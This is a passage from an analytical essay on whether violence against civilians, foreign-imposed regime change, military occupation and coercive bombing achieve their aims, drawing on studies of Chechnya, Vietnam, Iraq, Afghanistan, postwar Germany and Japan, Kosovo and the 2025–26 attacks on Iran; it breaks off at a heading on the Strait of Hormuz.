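States may also have won so often before 1914 because they were willing to harm civilians. MacDonald's *Civilized Barbarism* (2023) analyses 193 colonial wars between 1816 and 2003 and argues that colonial powers had distinctive incentives to harm civilians, which researchers miss when they study only civil wars or wars between states. Arreguín-Toft thinks such harm can defeat guerrillas, who need hiding places and a population that feeds them. Russia failed for years to subdue the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus, until its soldiers cut down much of Chechnya's forest and brought up heavy artillery. Resistance collapsed in 1859. But the Chechens rebelled again in 1877 and fought Moscow in two more wars from 1994.

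Most scholars have held that indiscriminate violence backfires. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, Lyall (2009) cites a review that lists at least a hundred studies and 45 historical cases supporting this view, but argues that much of the evidence is weak. Armies tend to strike where insurgents are already active, so insurgent attacks may be frequent afterward even if the strike did not cause them. Researchers also interview people who took up arms after losing relatives, but rarely those whom the same violence scared out of fighting.

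Lyall tried to avoid these problems by matching Chechen villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that it did not shell, and comparing how insurgent attacks changed in each. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, used a different kind of natural experiment, in South Vietnam. American planners used a computer to combine the answers to 169 questions into a security score for each hamlet, from 1 to 5. The computer rounded each score to a whole number before printing it, and planners were more likely to bomb hamlets with low printed scores. A hamlet that scored 2.49 was almost identical to one that scored 2.51, but the first appeared as a 2 and the second as a 3. Comparing such hamlets is close to comparing places that planners chose to bomb at random.

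| | Lyall | Dell and Querubin |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Chechnya, 2000–2005 | South Vietnam |
| Violence | Artillery fire on villages | Air strikes near hamlets |
| Comparison | Similar villages without shelling | Hamlets just across a rounding threshold |
| Insurgent attacks | 24 per cent fewer | 9 percentage points more likely |
| Other effects | Deadlier shelling did not bring more attacks | Local guerrilla squad 27 percentage points more likely |

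The Vietnamese figures compare no bombing with the average amount. Only 38 per cent of the observations had a local guerrilla squad, so an increase of 27 points is very large. Bombing also made the local government 25 points less likely to collect taxes and reduced access to primary schools. It led to more bombing too, because a hamlet that became less secure received a lower score in the next quarter and was then more likely to be bombed again. Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between areas under the US Army and the Marines. The Army relied on firepower, while the Marines placed soldiers in villages and spent more on development. The Viet Cong attacked less on the Marines' side, and people there thought better of the Americans and of their own government.

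The Vietnam study has the stronger design, because Lyall's depends on Russian fire having been close to random. Siroky and Dzutsati describe "harassment and interdiction", in which gunners fired at random intervals, on random days, with no sign of enemy movement. Dell and Querubin add that, in Lyall's account, the soldiers were often drunk. A writer in Duck of Minerva (*The Logic of Violence in Counterinsurgency*, 2009) doubted that this pattern was truly random. Lyall's comparison could also miss fighters who left a shelled village and took revenge elsewhere or years later. Even so, his result is hard to reconcile with the claim that indiscriminate violence always increases attacks.

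Civilian deaths can affect insurgencies differently in different wars. A 2010 study by Condra and colleagues, discussed by Dell and Querubin, found that civilian deaths caused by foreign and government forces led to more insurgent violence over the following months in Afghanistan but not in Iraq.

Zhukov (2023) suggests that a threshold could reconcile such findings, using evidence from Chechnya and cross-country comparisons. Below a certain level of violence, repression brings new resistance. Above it, the government destroys the opposition faster than the opposition can replace its losses, and civilians conclude that supporting the rebels is more dangerous than supporting the government, even if they blame the government for most of their suffering.

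In Zhukov's account, the threshold depends on the damage relative to the rebels' ability to recover. It cannot simply be a quantity of explosives, because the United States dropped about 500 pounds of ordnance for every inhabitant of South Vietnam, and the bombing still strengthened the Viet Cong. The Viet Cong could draw on North Vietnam, which had Soviet and Chinese support. The Chechens numbered about a million and had little outside help by the early 2000s. Zhukov's account would also explain why foreign support made such a large difference in Lyall and Wilson's data.

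A second difference is probably what frightened civilians could do. Lyall argues that people who blame the insurgents for drawing fire may petition them to leave, form militias against them or go over to the government. In Chechnya, Moscow increasingly handed the war to Chechen units under Akhmat Kadyrov and then his son Ramzan. These units gave civilians a local force to join, and they helped the Russians identify insurgents because many of their men were former rebels who knew whom to look for. In South Vietnam, bombing weakened the government that villagers would have had to turn to.

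A commander who hopes to win by violence alone would have to know beforehand how much violence is needed. That depends partly on the rebels' recruits, foreign suppliers and local sympathies, which are largely the things an outside army knows least about. A campaign that stops short of that level, because the government loses its resolve or the public objects, may leave the insurgency stronger than before.

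## Overthrowing a government and occupying its country

An army that cannot tell insurgents from civilians needs help from people who can. A defeated state's police, tax collectors and village headmen usually can, and a victor may hope to use them by taking over the government they work for. In foreign-imposed regime change, an outside power removes a state's government and installs or permits another. Some victors then go home, while others stay as occupiers, controlling the territory for a time without claiming it permanently. Either way, they usually want the defeated state never to threaten them again. Statistical research suggests that victors often achieve this but leave the country itself at war.

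### Peace between states and war inside them

Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008), in *Ensuring Peace*, studied every period of peace that followed a ceasefire between states from 1914 to 2001. Peace lasted longer when the victor had replaced the loser's government. The strength of the ceasefire agreement made almost no difference. Reiter later wrote in *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change* (2011) that a new government kept the peace more reliably than peacekeeping troops did.

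The effect also depended on the kind of government the victor imposed. It faded over time under a puppet, but not under a democracy. Barry Hashimoto, another of the three, gives a reason in *Poisoned Chalice or Just Poison?* (2017). Leaders in both countries eventually change, their interests diverge, and a puppet state lacks institutions to help contain the resulting disputes.

Downes and O'Rourke (2016), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, reached a gloomier conclusion. Using data on pairs of states from 1816 to 2000, they counted militarised disputes in the five or ten years after one state overthrew the other's government. Disputes became more common when the intervener changed only the leader or acted covertly. Changing the institutions as well made no clear difference, and restoring a leader who had recently lost power made disputes rarer.

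Hashimoto's 2017 review of this study makes several fair criticisms, although he had an earlier result to defend. The increases in conflict were small, between 0.5 and 2 percentage points a year. The data include no failed overt attempts at regime change, and a ten-year limit could miss a peace that lasts for generations. States that overthrow one another's governments are also unusually hostile to begin with, and statistical controls can account for this only if they capture whatever made them enemies.

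Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of cases. Lo and colleagues looked only at the aftermath of wars, when the loser's army had usually suffered badly. Downes and O'Rourke also included coups and secret operations, which leave the target's army intact and may leave its officers angry.

The record inside the defeated country is much worse. Peic and Reiter (2011), in *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change, State Power and Civil War Onset, 1920–2004*, found that regime change made civil war more likely almost only when it followed a war between states and changed the country's political institutions as well as its leader. Reiter estimates an eightfold increase after wars between states. He and Peic argue that war and purges damage the state's ability to reach its own territory through its police, officials, power stations and water supply. People who get nothing from the government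 have less reason to support it, and a government without police cannot stop them from joining its enemies.

The political scientist Alexander Downes writes in *Regime Change Doesn't Work* that more than 40 per cent of states that undergo foreign-imposed regime change have a civil war within ten years.

The two figures measure different things. Downes's 40 per cent is an unadjusted share of all regime changes, including covert ones. Since 1945 the average country has had a little under a 2 per cent chance of a new civil war in any year, so about one in six would have one within a decade anyway, and 40 per cent is between two and three times that rate. Peic and Reiter's figure adjusts for other differences between countries, covers five years, and applies only to regime changes that followed wars between states. It implies that a country's yearly risk would rise from 1 per cent to 8 per cent,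 for example, or about one chance in three over the five years. The estimates are therefore compatible, and both imply that many countries escape civil war.

Neither figure proves that the overthrow caused the war. Foreign powers tend to intervene in countries that are already violent, and some of the civil wars Downes counts were part of the fight to remove the old regime. *Foreign Imposed Regime Change and Civil War*, a 2011 post on the political science blog Good Authority, reports that Downes addressed this in a working paper by matching countries that had undergone regime change with similar ones that had not. The risk of civil war still rose clearly where outsiders had installed a new leader, but not where they had restored an old one. It rose most in poor or ethnically divided countries, and after defeat in a war between states. Matching cannot adjust for unrecorded differences between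 countries, but it is reassuring that Peic and Reiter's method also points to the importance of defeat in war.

Peic and Reiter's result also has weak points. Their data include the civil wars in Afghanistan, which they date to 2003, and in Iraq in 2004, and two cases can matter a good deal in a study of rare events. When they tried another scholar's measure of imposed institutions, they found no significant link with civil war.

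The peace between states and the war inside them probably have a common cause. A state whose army and ministries have collapsed can neither attack its neighbours nor police its own provinces. Reiter wrote in 2011 that Afghanistan and Iraq both had plenty of problems but that neither would attack a neighbour soon. A victor that cares only about its own borders might accept this outcome, even though the people of the defeated country suffer for it.

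### Scattered soldiers and leaders with two masters

In *Catastrophic Success* (2023), a study of regime changes over two centuries, Downes traces the violence that follows to two mechanisms.

If the overthrow breaks up the defeated army without killing or capturing its members, thousands of armed men go home or take to the countryside. They have lost their pay and status, but they still have military training and comrades they trust. Nobody has the authority to surrender for them, so each group has to guess whether the new rulers will leave it alone. When Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978, its army quickly beat the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that then ruled the country, in conventional battles. But the movement's leader, Pol Pot, escaped to the borderlands with many of his fighters, and they fought the occupiers and the new government for a decade.

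The other mechanism is that the new leader has to satisfy both a foreign patron that wants a loyal ally and a population that wants its own interests served. Pleasing one often angers the other.

Guatemala shows what can happen when a leader sides with the patron. After the United States helped overthrow President Jacobo Árbenz in 1954, the governments that followed took back land he had given to peasants. One of them let the CIA train Cuban exiles on Guatemalan soil, which offended many army officers. Some of these officers rebelled in November 1960, starting a civil war that lasted more than thirty years and killed about 200,000 people. The war began six years after the coup, outside Peic and Reiter's five-year limit. This may partly explain why they found war between states almost necessary for a later civil war, while Downes's essay also counts covert operations among the causes.

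Rwanda helped Laurent-Désiré Kabila take power in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1997. He was soon under pressure from Congolese who saw him as a foreign puppet, and in 1998 he ordered the Rwandan troops to leave. Rwanda then backed a new rebellion and sent its army back in, which started a war that drew in several other countries. Downes and O'Rourke use the case to show why removing a hostile leader seldom improves relations for long. A country's foreign policy depends on its position and its powerful groups as well as on its leader.

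### Iraq from 2003

In February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the US Army's chief of staff, told senators that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand troops. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, replied that it made no sense to need as many soldiers after the war as during it. The invasion began on 20 March, and American forces controlled central Baghdad by 9 April. About 150,000 foreign troops then had to keep order among some 25 million people. A 2020 policy paper from the Cato Institute, a think tank generally opposed to military intervention, argues that cognitive biases lead officials to dwell on how desirable regime change would be and avoid thinking about the resources it needs.

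In May Paul Bremer, the American who ran the occupation, barred senior members of Saddam Hussein's Baath party from public jobs and dissolved the army of nearly 400,000 men. Most of the soldiers had already gone home, and Bremer's defenders argue that no army was left to disband. But the order ended the soldiers' hope of getting their jobs back, and many still had weapons. The purge also removed people who knew how to run the power and water systems, and Reiter thinks the resulting shortages fed the insurgency. Sunni Arabs, perhaps a fifth of the population, had dominated the old state, and Sunni former soldiers made up much of the early resistance.

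Better tactics helped in places, as the contrast between the two American divisions in the north suggests, but the war spread. By 2006 Sunni and Shia militias were fighting each other as well as the Americans, and the United Nations counted more than 34,000 civilian deaths that year. In 2007 the United States raised its force to about 170,000. It also put roughly 100,000 local fighters on its payroll, most of them Sunni and many of them former insurgents. Violence fell sharply, but several things had changed at once, so nobody can say how much the payments contributed. They did restore some of the income that armed Sunnis had lost when the army was dissolved.

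Nouri al-Maliki, who became prime minister in 2006, faced the conflicting demands that Downes's theory describes. Washington wanted him to share power with Sunnis, but he relied on Shia parties, some close to Iran, that feared the return of the old rulers. In 2008 he insisted on a date for American withdrawal, and the last troops left in December 2011. His government then prosecuted leading Sunni politicians and failed to find jobs for many of the men the Americans had paid.

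In June 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State, whose commanders included former officers of Saddam's army, captured Mosul. At its height the group held about a third of Iraq. Iraqi forces, with American and Iranian help, finished retaking the territory in December 2017.

Nearly 4,500 American soldiers died in Iraq between 2003 and 2011, and counts of civilians killed in the violence since 2003 exceed 180,000. The invasion removed Saddam, who had attacked Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990, and no Iraqi government has invaded a neighbour since. But the gain in peace between states was smaller than this suggests, because Saddam had invaded no neighbour between 1991 and 2003, while Iraq was under sanctions and air patrols.

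### Afghanistan from 2001 to 2021

The United States attacked the Taliban government in October 2001 because it was sheltering al-Qaeda, which had carried out the attacks of 11 September. American aircraft and a few hundred special forces and intelligence officers, working with Afghan militias, drove the Taliban from every major city in about two months.

The Taliban army never surrendered as a whole. Its men went back to their villages or crossed into Pakistan, where the leaders rebuilt the movement. In December some Taliban commanders were ready to hand over Kandahar, their last city, if they were promised they could live quietly at home. Hamid Karzai, whom Afghan delegates had just chosen as interim leader, seemed open to this, but Rumsfeld ruled out such terms for the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar. A deal might have collapsed anyway, but it would have tested with little effort whether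 the Taliban would accept defeat when they were weakest.

The occupation was very small at first, with about 13,000 American and 10,000 other foreign soldiers in 2004 in a country of well over 20 million people. The force grew with the insurgency to about 100,000 American and 40,000 allied soldiers in 2011, then shrank to some 10,000 Americans in 2015 and 2,500 in January 2021.

In December 2009, President Obama announced that he would send 30,000 more troops to Afghanistan and start to withdraw them in July 2011. Edelstein (2004) had argued in *Occupational Hazards* that withdrawal deadlines rarely help an occupier, because a deadline reassures nobody if people doubt it, and if they believe it, the occupier's enemies can wait. The Taliban could wait in their refuge across the border.

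Karzai needed American money and soldiers to survive, but he also had to answer to Afghans whose relatives had died in American air strikes and night raids. He criticised the raids more and more openly, and in his last year in office he refused to sign an agreement that would let American troops stay. His successor, Ashraf Ghani, signed it in 2014. In February 2020, the United States excluded Ghani's government from its talks with the Taliban and signed an agreement with them, promising to leave by May 2021.

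Many Afghan soldiers now had reason to expect the Taliban to win. The security forces had American equipment and, on paper, around 300,000 members, but in the summer of 2021 whole units surrendered after negotiating with the Taliban through local elders. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August, two weeks before the last American soldiers left. More than 65,000 Afghan soldiers and police and about 2,400 American troops had died in the war.

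### Germany and Japan after 1945

Before the invasion of Iraq, its supporters often cited West Germany and Japan, which had become peaceful democracies and American allies. Neither country has fought its former enemies in more than eighty years. The table compares Edelstein's troop figures with approximate populations.

| | Foreign troops | Troops per 1,000 people | Armed resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
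| West Germany after 1945 | 400,000 | 9 | Almost none |
| Japan in 1945 | 450,000 | 6 | Almost none |
| Iraq in 2003–04 | 150,000 | 6 | Large insurgency |
| Afghanistan in 2004 | 23,000 | 1 | Growing insurgency |

These numbers are rough, since forces grew and shrank, and the Allies had millions of men in Germany when it surrendered. But Iraq had about as many foreign soldiers per person as Japan, so garrison size cannot explain the difference between those two occupations, though it may explain part of Afghanistan's trouble.

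How the wars ended probably explains more. In 1945 the German high command signed a surrender, and the Japanese emperor announced the end of the war by radio. The Allies held millions of German soldiers as prisoners and released them over several years, while Japan's own ministries demobilised its forces. Both armies ceased to exist, as Iraq's did, but the Allies and the Japanese ministries managed the soldiers' return home, and few of the men had any organisation to go back to.

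Edelstein also stresses how much destruction Japan had suffered. About three million Japanese had died, and American bombers had burned large parts of more than sixty cities. People could see that the old regime had failed, and many needed the occupier's help to rebuild. He contrasts this with Korea, where American troops arrived in the same year. Korea had come through the war relatively unharmed and wanted independence after decades of Japanese rule, so Koreans were much less willing to accept another foreign army.

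Precise weapons may therefore have a drawback for an occupier. The 2003 invasion of Iraq toppled Saddam's government in three weeks but left most of its supporters alive and unconvinced that they had lost. Edelstein advises states to choose a military strategy that creates the conditions for a successful occupation. Taken literally, this could justify wrecking a country so that it will accept its occupier. The evidence that this would work is poor, because Afghanistan was already one of the most damaged countries in the world in 2001, and an insurgency still formed there.

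In Japan the Americans kept the emperor and governed through the existing bureaucracy, partly because few of them knew the language, though they excluded about 200,000 people from public office. In their zone of Germany they ruled more directly and removed Nazi officials, but the Cold War led them to abandon the purge by 1949. Both occupations worked, so Edelstein doubts that the choice between direct and indirect rule matters much. But neither country went long without a functioning administration.

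Occupiers that kept local officials in office could still dictate terms to them. Marcum (2015) argues in *To Dictate the Peace*, a doctoral dissertation on 137 occupations, that an occupier mostly has to win over the country's elite, who risk their careers by complying. Marcum thinks the occupier does best to offer them terms they can only accept or refuse, because this shows who will cooperate. In February 1946 the Americans handed Japan's ministers a draft constitution and warned that they might put it to the public directly if the cabinet refused. The cabinet gave way after the Americans also hinted that accepting the draft was the best way to protect the emperor, whom some of the Allies wanted to put on trial.

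Fear of the Soviet Union then gave both the occupiers and the occupied a reason to keep cooperating. John McCloy, the senior American official in West Germany from 1949, recalled that in Berlin, where the danger was closest, Americans "could do no wrong". Yoshida Shigeru, a conservative prime minister who disliked many American reforms, credited General Douglas MacArthur with saving Japan from partition. The threat to Japan may have been largely imaginary, since there is evidence that Stalin had already left the country to the Americans.

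The communist threat also came rather late in Japan. American policy shifted from punishing Japanese industry to rebuilding it only around 1947 or 1948, after two calm years of occupation. Fear of communism therefore better explains why the Americans stayed and spent money than why the Japanese did not resist at the start. In Germany that fear mattered from the beginning, because millions of people had fled the Soviet army.

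Germany and Japan were also well placed to recover. They had skilled workers, engineers and experienced officials, and Japan paid twice as much towards the occupation as it received in American aid. *Forced to Be Free?* (Monten and Downes, 2013) finds that outsiders rarely succeed in imposing democracy unless the target country is economically developed and fairly homogeneous and has had representative government before. Germany and Japan met these conditions much better than Iraq or Afghanistan.

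One test of whether a peace rests on consent is what the loser does after the garrison goes home. American troops have never entirely left either country, so that test is still to come. Another test is whether the loser stays an ally once it can rearm. West Germany began to rebuild its army in the 1950s, and both countries became rich enough to arm themselves heavily, yet both stayed allies. An allied garrison that guards against a common enemy is also very different from an army that holds down a hostile population.

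### Edelstein's occupations

The occupations of Germany and Japan are famous because they went well. For a fairer sample, Edelstein judged 24 occupations since 1815, excluding colonies, annexations and most brief interventions. He asked whether each had achieved enough in the long run to justify its cost, and found that seven were mostly successes, four were mixed and thirteen were mostly failures. He argued that success usually takes a long time, but that a long occupation provokes nationalism in the occupied country and impatience in the occupying one. Three conditions can ease this problem: a population that sees a need for the occupation, a threat that both sides fear, and a believable promise to leave.

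| Edelstein's judgement of each case | Success | Mixed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population needed help | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Needed it in part | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Did not need it | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Shared external threat | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Threat from inside the country | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| No threat | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Promise to leave highly credible | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderately credible | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Hardly credible | 0 | 2 | 10 |

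The pattern is striking, but the seven cases with a shared threat all began between 1943 and 1945, so they are closer to one historical episode than to seven separate tests. Knowing how an occupation turned out may also influence judgments about whether people "needed" it or believed its promises. Edelstein concedes that the conditions are partly effects of success, because a well-run occupation makes its promises easier to believe.

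His one success outside that period is the Allied occupation of northern France from 1815 to 1818, after Napoleon's final defeat. Marcum emphasizes this case because the French government carried out costly terms even though no outside enemy threatened France and the occupying army avoided coercion. The occupiers had limited aims and a king to work with, and they left after three years. The occupation of the Rhineland after 1918 appeared similar but failed.

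Edelstein judges whether an occupation succeeded for the occupier, which is not the same as whether it produced durable peace. He counts the Soviet occupation of North Korea from 1945 to 1948 as a success because the country stayed in the communist camp, although North Korea invaded South Korea two years later. He counts the Soviet occupation of eastern Austria as a failure because the Austrians rejected communism, although Austria has been at peace ever since.

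Edelstein's 24 cases exclude four recent occupations because it was too early to judge them. He thought Iraq was heading for failure, and Afghanistan also lacked most of his conditions for success. He was pessimistic about Bosnia and Kosovo too, where ethnic groups distrusted each other and neighbouring states had claims. Large-scale war has not returned to Bosnia since 1995 or to Kosovo since 1999, though both still have small foreign forces. If the measure is peace, these cases count against his prediction. The difference from Iraq may be that many local people had asked for the soldiers to come.

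The theory's most useful practical claim is about the promise to leave. An occupier has a commitment problem of its own, because the people under its control cannot make it keep that promise. Edelstein favours returning power in stages, as long as the population cooperates. The Allies did this in Italy from 1943, returning the south to Italian officials while still fighting in the north, so that Italians further north could see the promise being kept. Returning power in stages avoids a deadline that enemies can wait out, but it requires some initial trust, which the occupier of a bitterly divided country may never get.

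His later book extended the list to 26 cases. According to *Occupational Hazards*, the Cato Institute's page for an event about the book, he still saw the same paradox.

### Why people resist an occupier

Reiter and Peic could not confirm statistically that occupation troops made civil war more likely after a regime change, although Reiter writes that few things are more likely than the presence of foreign soldiers to make a population support an insurgency. In another check, they added fifteen countries that foreign powers, mostly Germany, had occupied between 1937 and 1945. By their definition, a civil war began in only one, Yugoslavia. Other occupied countries had resistance movements, but the fighting either stayed below their threshold for a civil war or did not count as one for other reasons.

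Ferwerda and Miller (2014), in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, tested whether occupiers face less resistance when they let local people govern. After defeating France in 1940, Germany occupied the north and west directly and left the rest to a French government based at Vichy. Ferwerda and Miller argued that the placement of the line between the zones was arbitrary at the local level. If so, comparing towns just on either side of it is close to an experiment, like the comparison of Vietnamese hamlets near a rounding threshold.

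There was significantly less resistance on the Vichy side. Ferwerda and Miller attribute this to co-optation, arguing that groups with a share in government had something to lose and mostly stayed out of the resistance. Violence was greater where the groups that Vichy excluded were strong. This would be a political explanation for resistance that an occupier could act on.

Kocher and Monteiro's *Lines of Demarcation* (2016) disputed the result. It accepted that violent resistance near the line was more frequent on the German side, but the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's summary of the project behind the article, *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44*, attributes the difference to strategic railways. Saboteurs attack railways that carry troops and supplies, so if more of those railways ran through the German zone, there would be more attacks there even if people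 on both sides hated the Germans equally. German planners also had good reason to keep important railways on their own side. If they did, the line was not arbitrary near those railways, where it mattered most.

They argue more broadly that a natural experiment depends on good historical knowledge, because researchers have to establish why the line was drawn where it was. A further complication is that German troops moved into the Vichy zone in November 1942, before armed resistance became widespread, so by the time it did, the contrast was between two kinds of administration under the same army. The evidence for co-optation therefore looks much weaker than it first did, although Iraq in 2007 and Sudan under British rule suggest that giving former enemies a stake can reduce violence.

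The political scientist Keith Darden thinks much of the answer lies in earlier history. In a paper that the political science blog Good Authority quotes at length, he studied Soviet provinces that Germany occupied during the Second World War and the Soviet Union then retook. The best predictors of armed uprising were favourable terrain and what a province's first schools had taught people about their national identity. Where the first schools were Soviet or taught a pro-Russian curriculum, people stayed remarkably loyal to the Soviet Union. In places such as western Ukraine, where children had learned a separate national identity before Soviet rule, insurgents kept fighting the Soviets long after the war ended.

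These factors predicted uprisings better than how the occupier had treated the population, how long it had stayed or how far away the front was. If Darden is right, most people have made up their minds before an occupier arrives, and good conduct or reconstruction money will change them only slowly. Provinces did not receive their schools at random, however. Those with national schooling had often been outside the Soviet Union until 1939 or 1940, so their people remembered life before Soviet rule and had recently seen Soviet police arrest and deport their neighbours. It is difficult to separate the effect of the schools from the effect of those memories.

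Japan and Germany are harder for Darden's account to explain. Few countries had taught national loyalty so thoroughly, yet their people hardly resisted occupation. Strong national feeling may make people follow national leaders in surrender as well as in war. Japanese soldiers had fought in the emperor's name, and he told them to stop. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the victors removed or refused to deal with the leaders whose orders the fighters might have obeyed.

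## Winning from the air without occupying

A victor that controls the air can leave the enemy's government in place and bomb until it accepts terms, without paying for a garrison. That government still has the authority to surrender, and insurgents have no foreign patrols to ambush. But the government can refuse the terms, or accept them and later break them.

### What bombing has to change

A government that holds a disputed province worth 1 can expect q − b from holding out, where q is its chance of keeping the province and b is the further losses it would suffer. It does better to yield if the attacker's terms would leave it a share s greater than q − b. Bombing can raise b by making the country suffer, or lower q by destroying the forces that hold the province. If q is 0.7, b is 0.1 and s is 0.2, the attacker would have to raise b above 0.5 or push q below 0.3 to make yielding the better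 choice.

Bombing gives a government a reason to yield only if yielding would prevent further losses, so an attacker that has already destroyed everything it is willing to destroy has nothing left to threaten. A government may also hold out, even when its chances are poor, if it expects to lose everything by yielding or expects the bombing to continue anyway.

The political scientist Robert Pape (1996), in *Bombing to Win*, called the first approach punishment and the second denial, and argued that bombing works when it defeats the enemy's military strategy. In *Hammer and Anvil*, a 2022 summary of this research, he reports that the book covered 40 cases from the First World War to 1991. When bombing succeeded, the reason was usually denial. Punishing civilians rarely if ever worked, and neither did decapitation, the killing of leaders, unless the attacker combined it with something stronger.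 Even denial usually takes nearly as much time and resources as fighting to the end.

Pape's best illustration is Vietnam. American bombing of the North from 1965 to 1968 achieved nothing, while similar bombing in 1972 helped bring the North to the negotiating table and halted its operations in the South for several years. The 1972 campaign did this even though it killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage. Pape attributes the difference to the North's shift from guerrilla warfare, which needs few supplies, to a conventional invasion, which needs roads, fuel and massed troops. The comparison is imperfect because by 1972 the United States had also stopped insisting that Northern troops leave the South, which gave the North better terms.

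Pape therefore thinks that air power works best with an army on the ground. Enemy troops who gather to stop the army make easy targets for aircraft, and troops who scatter lose to the army. The army can be a local one. In 1995, for example, American aircraft bombed the Bosnian Serbs while Croat and Bosnian forces attacked them on the ground.

Pape's categories also include "risk", a gradual increase in bombing. According to the online magazine War on the Rocks, scholars have criticised the categories as too mechanistic. The objection has some force, because bombing a refinery both makes civilians poorer and stops tanks. A researcher therefore has some freedom in deciding which effect made a government yield.

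### Kosovo in 1999

In 1998 and early 1999 Serbian forces were fighting Albanian insurgents in Kosovo, a Serbian province with a large Albanian majority. NATO demanded that the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milosevic, accept a settlement that put foreign troops in the province, and began bombing when he refused. Pape (2026), in *Why escalation favours Iran*, writes that NATO had planned three days of strikes on 51 targets. Milosevic instead sent 30,000 troops into Kosovo, and they drove more than a million Albanians from their homes. He gave in after 78 days of bombing, in which NATO lost nobody in combat.

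Researchers disagree about why Milosevic yielded. Pape thinks he feared an invasion. NATO had placed more than 35,000 combat troops on Kosovo's borders and widened the supply roads in Albania, and the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin said publicly that NATO had a plan for a ground operation. The bombing had killed about 500 Serbian civilians, few by historical standards, and NATO was hitting fewer and fewer new strategic targets. Hosmer (2001), in *The Conflict Over Kosovo*, a study for the research organisation RAND, concluded that Milosevic expected far more destructive bombing if he rejected the terms of 2 June, and thought it would threaten his hold on power. Pape's explanation is denial, while Hosmer's is closer to punishment. Both threats were growing in the same weeks, so we cannot tell from the timing of the surrender which explanation is right.

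The terms also improved for Yugoslavia. Before the war, NATO had wanted its troops to be able to move throughout the country. The final agreement confined them to Kosovo, gave the United Nations authority over the province and left it formally part of Yugoslavia. Milosevic could tell Serbs that this was better than the deal he had turned down.

Kosovo has gone 27 years without large-scale war, which NATO secured with ground troops as well as air power. Its soldiers entered the province as the Serbian forces left, under a mandate that, as NATO describes it, includes deterring renewed hostility. NATO's *KFOR Placemat* (2026) listed 4,636 troops there in February. In June, Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that the alliance planned to reduce the force over the coming year because security had improved. NATO occupied the disputed territory, where most people welcomed it, but did not occupy the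 rest of Serbia. Serbs themselves removed Milosevic in October 2000, after a disputed election. Serbia has lived with the result but still does not recognise Kosovo's independence.

### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

After Iraq seized Kuwait in August 1990, a coalition led by the United States bombed the Iraqi army for about six weeks and then needed only a hundred hours on the ground to expel it. Pape estimates that the air strikes killed more than 30,000 Iraqi soldiers, led another 100,000 to desert and destroyed 2,500 pieces of heavy equipment. The campaign was highly successful as denial, since it left Iraq unable to hold Kuwait, and a few hundred coalition troops died.

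The coalition stopped once it had freed Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power. In March 1991 Shia Arabs in the south and Kurds in the north rebelled, and his remaining troops crushed them, killing tens of thousands. The ceasefire had grounded his planes but let him fly helicopters, which his forces used against the rebels.

The victors then tried to manage a hostile government from outside. The United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes under inspection and refused to lift heavy economic sanctions until it complied. American, British and, at first, French aircraft patrolled the north, and later the south as well, to keep Iraqi aircraft out. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, who left in December 1998. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days immediately afterwards and invaded in 2003.

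American investigators found after the invasion that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991 and had not rebuilt a nuclear programme. The coercion had thus achieved its main aim, but the American government did not know it. In Fearon's account of war, a strong state may be unable to prove its strength. Iraq was a weak state that never convincingly proved it had disarmed, partly because Saddam wanted Iran to believe that he might still have banned weapons.

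Pape argues that the air patrols of the 1990s only set the stage for the invasion, because control of the air does not bring political control and leaves the enemy a plausible threat. This is true but incomplete, since the arrangement held for twelve years. The attacks of 11 September 2001, in which Iraq had no part, probably did more than any change in Iraq to make American leaders unwilling to tolerate uncertainty about the threat. The invasion removed the hostile government, but the occupiers then faced an insurgency, which they had avoided by bombing from a distance.

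### Two attacks on Iran

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and armed forces, killing senior commanders and nuclear scientists. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire two days later ended what became known as the Twelve-Day War.

President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the nuclear programme, but within days reports emerged that Iran had stored highly enriched uranium at an underground site that the bombs had not damaged. Iran then kept international inspectors out of the bombed facilities. The attack had reduced Iran's capabilities, but it also left outsiders knowing less about them, as had happened in Iraq when inspectors left in 1998. Bombing a recovering enemy without conquering it can only gain time, and this campaign gained eight months.

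In those months the United Nations restored sanctions, Iran's currency collapsed, and in January 2026 security forces killed thousands of protesters. American and Iranian officials were negotiating over Iran's nuclear program when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. Israel alone reported hitting 500 military targets. The first strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989, and several other top officials. Trump called on Iranians to overthrow their government, and a week later wrote that he would make no deal except "unconditional surrender". In the model's terms, he was offering Iran's leaders an s of about zero.

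Iran had prepared for the loss of its leaders by dispersing command, so that regional units could fight without orders from Tehran. These units launched missiles and drones within hours. Senior clerics soon chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him. Pape, writing two weeks into the war, counted at least nine countries that Iran had struck or aimed at, most of them hosts to American forces. He calls this horizontal escalation, in which a state that cannot match its enemy's firepower spreads the war to more countries, so that its enemy must also manage frightened allies, energy prices and voters. He thinks killing a leader encourages this because the regime needs to show quickly that it still functions.

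Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of American forces in the Middle East, said in March that his staff were using AI tools to sort large amounts of data much faster than people could, and that humans made the final decisions about what to strike. Such tools help most with targets that an attacker can find and is willing to hit. They are less useful for getting a surviving government to stop fighting, or for dealing with mines that a crew can drop from a small boat.

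### The Strait of Hormuz

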